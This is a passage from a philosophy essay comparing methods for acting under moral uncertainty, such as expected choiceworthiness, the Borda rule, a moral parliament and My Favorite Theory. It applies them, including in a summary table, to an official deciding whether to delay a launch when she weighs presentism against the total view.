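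Gustafsson gave up My Favorite Theory for a different reason: it can commit a person to a plan that is worse than another on every view she takes seriously. He considers having her choose a plan at the start and stick to it, but she would then have to ignore moral arguments she learned along the way, and it is hard to see why her earlier judgment should take priority. Maximizing expected value avoids such plans as long as she keeps the same exchange rate between views, so he thinks it may be the best approach even if the rate is arbitrary. This gives the official a reason to maximize, but no reason to delay. She would be equally consistent if she always counted a life-year a thousand times as much on her person-affecting view, and then she would launch.

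In a moral parliament, which Baker lists among the methods that avoid fanaticism, each view gets delegates in proportion to the official's credence in it, and the delegates debate and bargain. If the only question is whether to delay, the 90 delegates who oppose delay outvote the 10 totalists. If there are several issues, the totalists could offer their votes on matters they care less about in return for the delay. Existing people stand to lose 2.6 years each from the delay, so the concessions would have to be large. The bargain also depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree, which someone has to decide beforehand.

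### The methods on one case

The table applies each method to the running case, with 0.9 credence in presentism and 0.1 in the total view. Percentages in the third column are credences in the total view unless otherwise noted. The last row covers the view that moral uncertainty makes no difference to what a person ought to do.

| Method | Verdict | What would change it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
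| Expected choiceworthiness, existing life-year as the unit | Delay | Credence below 0.06% | A view can decide at a minute credence |
| Expected choiceworthiness, extinction equally bad on both views | Launch | Credence above 27% | Converts to the total view must value their neighbors far less |
| Range or variance normalization over the two options | Launch | Credence above 50%, or adding a permanent ban to the options | Ignores how much is at stake |
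| Variance normalization over all possible choices | Unclear | Depends on how rare choices about extinction are | Nobody can work out the scale |
| Ceiling of 30 trillion life-years on future lives | Launch | Credence above 14%, or above 0.02% in an uncapped version | Lives beyond the ceiling count for almost nothing |
| Ceiling of 100 billion life-years on each view's stakes | Launch | A ceiling above 190 billion | Hides large differences in stakes |
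| Borda rule | Launch | Credence above 50%, or extra options | Ignores the size of every gap |
| Combining comparable views first, then voting | Delay | Over 50% credence in views that only rank options | Giving up a view can bring about what it favored |
| Risk-weighted utility, squared probabilities | Delay | Credence below 2.5% | Depends on which option she sets at zero |
| Leaving out views she knows to be false | Delay | Knowing that the total view is false | Any view that might be true can still swamp the rest |
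| Desire on the supposition of each view | Depends on her | Delay if she would want it over nine times as much | Allows weak moral concern, and suits public bodies badly |
| My Favorite Theory | Launch | Splitting presentism into versions below 10% each | Ignores stakes, and can require plans that are worse on every view |
| Moral parliament | Launch on a simple vote | Bargains over several issues | Depends on the agenda and the bargaining rules |
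| Doing what the true view requires | Unknown | Finding out which view is true | Gives no guidance |

The delay depends on the assumptions that an existing life-year has about the same value on both views and that future life-years keep adding value as their number grows. Each method that clearly favors launching lacks at least one of these assumptions or leaves out the sizes of the stakes. Maximizing an expected value is not enough to produce the delay, since the official can do that and still launch if she uses extinction as the anchor. It is also not necessary, because she still delays when she squares the probabilities.

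Replacing the official's moral uncertainty with factual uncertainty helps to show whether those assumptions lead to fanaticism. Suppose she is certain of the total view but 90 percent sure that an incurable loss of fertility will prevent any more births, whatever she decides. Existing people would still lose 21 billion life-years if she chose delay, and there would be a 10 percent chance that the large future was possible. The calculation is the same as before, yet few people would call her a fanatic for protecting that chance. So if she accepts the common unit, swamping at 10 percent credence in the original case mostly comes from taking the stakes seriously.

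The method is more to blame when the credence is one in a billion. The result then depends on multiplying a tiny credence by a value with no limit, and the official could refuse to do that without changing her decision in the running case. The method is also to blame if the two views have no common unit, because the result then depends on an exchange rate that somebody chose.

Someone who would delay in the fertility case but launch in the running case has to treat moral uncertainty differently from uncertainty about facts, a possibility that Greaves and Ord leave open. One reason to do so is political. When the official gambles on the facts, citizens who share her aims can regard her as gambling on their behalf. If she delays because of the total view, some of them will die for the sake of a moral view that they reject and that she thinks is probably false.
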